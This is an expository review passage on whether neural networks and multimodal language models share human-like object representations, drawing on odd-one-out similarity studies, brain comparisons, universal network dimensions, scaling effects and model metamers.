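In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 received only names and written descriptions of the objects.

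| | People | Gemini | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by 66 dimensions | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Highest possible, given inconsistent answers | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | – | 42 | 31 |

People and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions by a looser standard, a correlation above 0.2. These included animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for features such as white, red, black, tubular objects and grid patterns. The models had separate dimensions for things such as vegetables, livestock and headwear, which people mostly treated as parts of broader groups.

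Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions in the models to match the human number, so the matching total is not a finding. The figure of 38 is also generous, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.2 share only 4% of their variation. The missing colours are more informative in Gemini, which was given the photographs, than in ChatGPT-3.5, which was given general descriptions that often wouldn't mention colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for about 4,400 words. Models trained on language matched people's ratings much better on features unrelated to the senses and movement than on sensory and motor features, and visual training improved the match.

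A model's choices may also be more human-like than its internal representations. Du and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-VL, a model whose internals they could read. The similarities implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while those in its image representations had a correlation of 0.42. One possible explanation is that the model had learned from text which things people group together. Another is that the researchers took the representations from the part of the model that processes images, and its later, language-processing layers were more human-like.

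In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people made the same choice on 47% of triplets of materials, compared with 33% expected from guessing. How good that is depends on how often people agree with each other about materials. Newer models still have odd gaps in their visual abilities. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects in clinical vision tests but bad at comparing the lengths of lines.

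### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the task to VGG-16, an older image classifier. The network can't answer questions, so they calculated its choices from its next-to-last layer. For each of 20 million triplets, they found the two pictures with the largest inner product in that layer and counted the third as the odd one out. These choices gave 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

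The two tables of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined steadily for the rest. Two experts judged what each dimension was about, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most human dimensions concerned meaning, such as "food", while more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance or a mixture of appearance and meaning. Even dimensions with the same name differed. The network's "animal" dimension was low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh.

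People and the network often chose the same object while relying on different dimensions, so their agreement on answers makes them look more alike than they are. Four other networks also emphasized appearance, though the emphasis was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

Some of this gap may come from how networks weight information. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear map from networks' representations to human judgments on one dataset, and the map also improved agreement on two others. The networks therefore already contained much of the information people use, but weighted it differently. They also represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly.

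### Brains of people and monkeys

Brain recordings let researchers compare minds without relying on what anyone says or chooses. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared how human and monkey brains responded to the same 92 pictures. The human data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and the monkey data came from electrodes that recorded single neurons. These two kinds of data can't be matched directly, so the researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare which pictures each species' brain treated as different.

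In both humans and monkeys, activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, separated living from non-living things and faces from bodies. Monkeys have no words for these categories, so language can't be the only source of them, though both species could have inherited them from a common ancestor.

In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found that activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex explained people's similarity judgments better than activity in other visual areas did. But people's judgments also separated humans from other animals and natural from artificial objects, distinctions that the IT activity did not emphasise. A network could therefore closely resemble IT cortex and still miss distinctions that people make.

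### Dimensions that many networks share

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) asked whether the parts of a network that resemble the brain are the parts it shares with other networks. They compared three sets of trained networks: 20 with different random starting values, 19 with different architectures, and 9 with different training tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. They split the activity in each layer into its principal components, which gave more than 200,000 dimensions.

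Each dimension received two scores, both based on responses to 872 photographs. Universality measures how well a weighted sum of another network's activity predicts the dimension, taking the median over all other networks in the set. Brain similarity measures how well fMRI activity predicts the dimension, averaged over eight people.

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, but a few scored high on both. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.61 to 0.68. Some of this correlation arises because larger components are easier to predict. When Chen and Bonner controlled for a component's rank in size, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Hardly any dimensions were brain-like but found in only a few networks. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these were much less brain-like and mostly reflected simple properties such as brightness gradients.

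Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, and its RSA score with the visual cortex stayed about the same or rose slightly. RSA mostly reflects the largest dimensions, so these scores can't show whether networks also share the thousands of smaller ones that people have in common. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people's brains share dimensions across a range of nearly four orders of magnitude, most of them with little variance.

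### What the shared dimensions are about

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended this approach to 162 models and 22,248 pictures of the THINGS objects. They split each model's table of similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions and paired these one to one with the dimensions of every other model. They defined a dimension's universality as its average match across the other models, after null calibration.

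The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical ceiling of 0.84 for repeated runs on the same model. Volunteers who looked at the top pictures for each dimension found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had something to do with the kind of object shown. This complicates the earlier finding that networks emphasise appearance. The dimensions peculiar to a network contribute as much to its similarities as the universal ones do, so a comparison with one network picks up both.

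Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%. Both figures are much closer to the 33% expected from guessing than to the human ceiling of about 67%.

The researchers argue that no single factor, such as architecture, training task or data, explains universality. Several of their comparisons involved only nine or ten models, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Their results also suggest that training data and task have some influence. Among four similar networks, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. Among networks with the same design and training pictures, those trained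 to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions.

This matters because people chose those categories. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models were mostly built for tasks people find useful. Chen and Bonner make a related point: if every network in a set learned to count red pixels, counting red pixels would be universal in that set without being a natural way to see the world. The 2026 study also examined nine models given extra training on human similarity judgments, and eight became more universal. So universal dimensions seem to be human-like, but it remains uncertain whether that is because of the world or because people designed the training.

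### Size, training and the choice of pictures

Researchers can separate such causes by training their own networks and varying one factor at a time. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv3, which learns from unlabeled pictures. They compared versions of it with recordings from fMRI and from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks brain activity over fractions of a second. Their main measure, the encoding score, is the correlation between actual brain activity and predictions made from weighted sums of the network's activity, tested on pictures not used to fit the weights.

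| Parameters | Average encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Larger networks scored consistently but only slightly higher, with a roughly 50-fold increase in size adding 0.011. Training mattered more, raising the score of a version with 7 billion parameters from 0.03 to 0.09, though this average is hard to compare with those in the table, where much smaller networks score higher. All these scores are averages over much of the brain, without correction for noisy recordings. The best location reached 0.45.

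The network came to resemble visual areas early in training and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, much later. Regions that it matched later also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation covers only a few regions, but it may mean that some visual summaries are harder to learn for both brains and networks.

Raugel and colleagues also trained three copies of one network on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, so some of the resemblance doesn't depend on photographs of human surroundings. But the copy trained on everyday photographs resembled the brain most, even in the first visual area of the cortex. This favours partial convergence, in which systems learn some of the same features from very different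 images and share additional features when they have a common environment. All the networks came from one family, so other designs might behave differently.

### What a regression can hide

The encoding score is a form of linear predictivity, so here too a high score is weak evidence that the network resembles the brain. Suppose a network has 4,000 neurons, and 20 of them respond as some part of the brain does. The regression can give those 20 large weights and the rest weights near zero, and the score will be high even though most of the network is nothing like the brain. Testing on new pictures stops overfitting from raising the score, but it doesn't solve this problem.

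Chen and Bonner's method partly answers the objection because it predicts each of the network's dimensions from the brain, instead of only predicting the brain from the network, so it reveals the many dimensions that have no counterpart in the brain. When they repeated the analysis by matching dimensions one to one, without weighted sums, they found much the same pattern.

The choice of score can still change the conclusion. When Du and colleagues compared their models' dimensions with brain activity, ChatGPT-3.5 reached about 60% of the performance of the human dimensions under RSA but 90% under regression. This difference makes sense because regression, unlike RSA, can reweight the dimensions. Rankings also depend on the measure. Larger networks get higher brain scores than smaller ones in Raugel's study, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on agreement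 with human judgments, and the 2026 study found no link between a model's size and its universality. The three studies used different networks, so the measures may not be the only cause, but any claim that a model is "more human-like" needs to specify the measure used.

### Pictures that only a network can recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested which differences between inputs have little effect on a network's activity. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A model metamer of a dog photograph, for example, is a different picture that produces almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a network.

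The researchers made one by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the layer's activity matched its response to the dog. Every later layer then matched too, so the network still classified the picture as a dog. Participants saw the picture and chose which of 16 categories it belonged to. If the network ignored only differences that don't matter to people, the participants should have recognised the dog.

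People usually recognised the pictures when the match was at an early layer. At the last layers, recognition fell close to the 6% expected from guessing, and many of the pictures looked like noise. The first five networks tested included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so a high score on such a benchmark does not guarantee that a network ignores the same things as people. Networks that recognise spoken words had the same problem, and their metamers sounded like noise.

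Metamers were still hard for people to recognise when networks were trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause errors, made the metamers much easier to recognise, but still harder than ordinary photographs. Resistance to such alterations was not enough by itself, because two networks with different modifications were about equally resistant, yet one network's metamers were far easier to recognise.

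A defender of convergence can reply that nobody meets such pictures in ordinary life, and that people might have equally strange metamers. Researchers can't look for those in the same way, because they can't read a layer of a human brain and adjust a picture to match it. *MAME*, a method from 2026, instead uses people's responses to guide the search. The reply has some force, since two systems could share an abstraction over all normal inputs and differ only outside them. But the test was lenient, because people only had to name the right category and didn't have to find the two pictures indistinguishable. The result shows that the network's summary of a dog leaves out things people need to recognize one.

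Feather and colleagues also tested networks on each other's metamers. The metamers that other networks failed to recognise tended to be the ones that people couldn't recognise either. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network, which fits the finding that the dimensions networks share are the most brain-like. If that pattern holds more widely, an abstraction found in many independently trained networks is more likely to match a human one than an abstraction found in only one.
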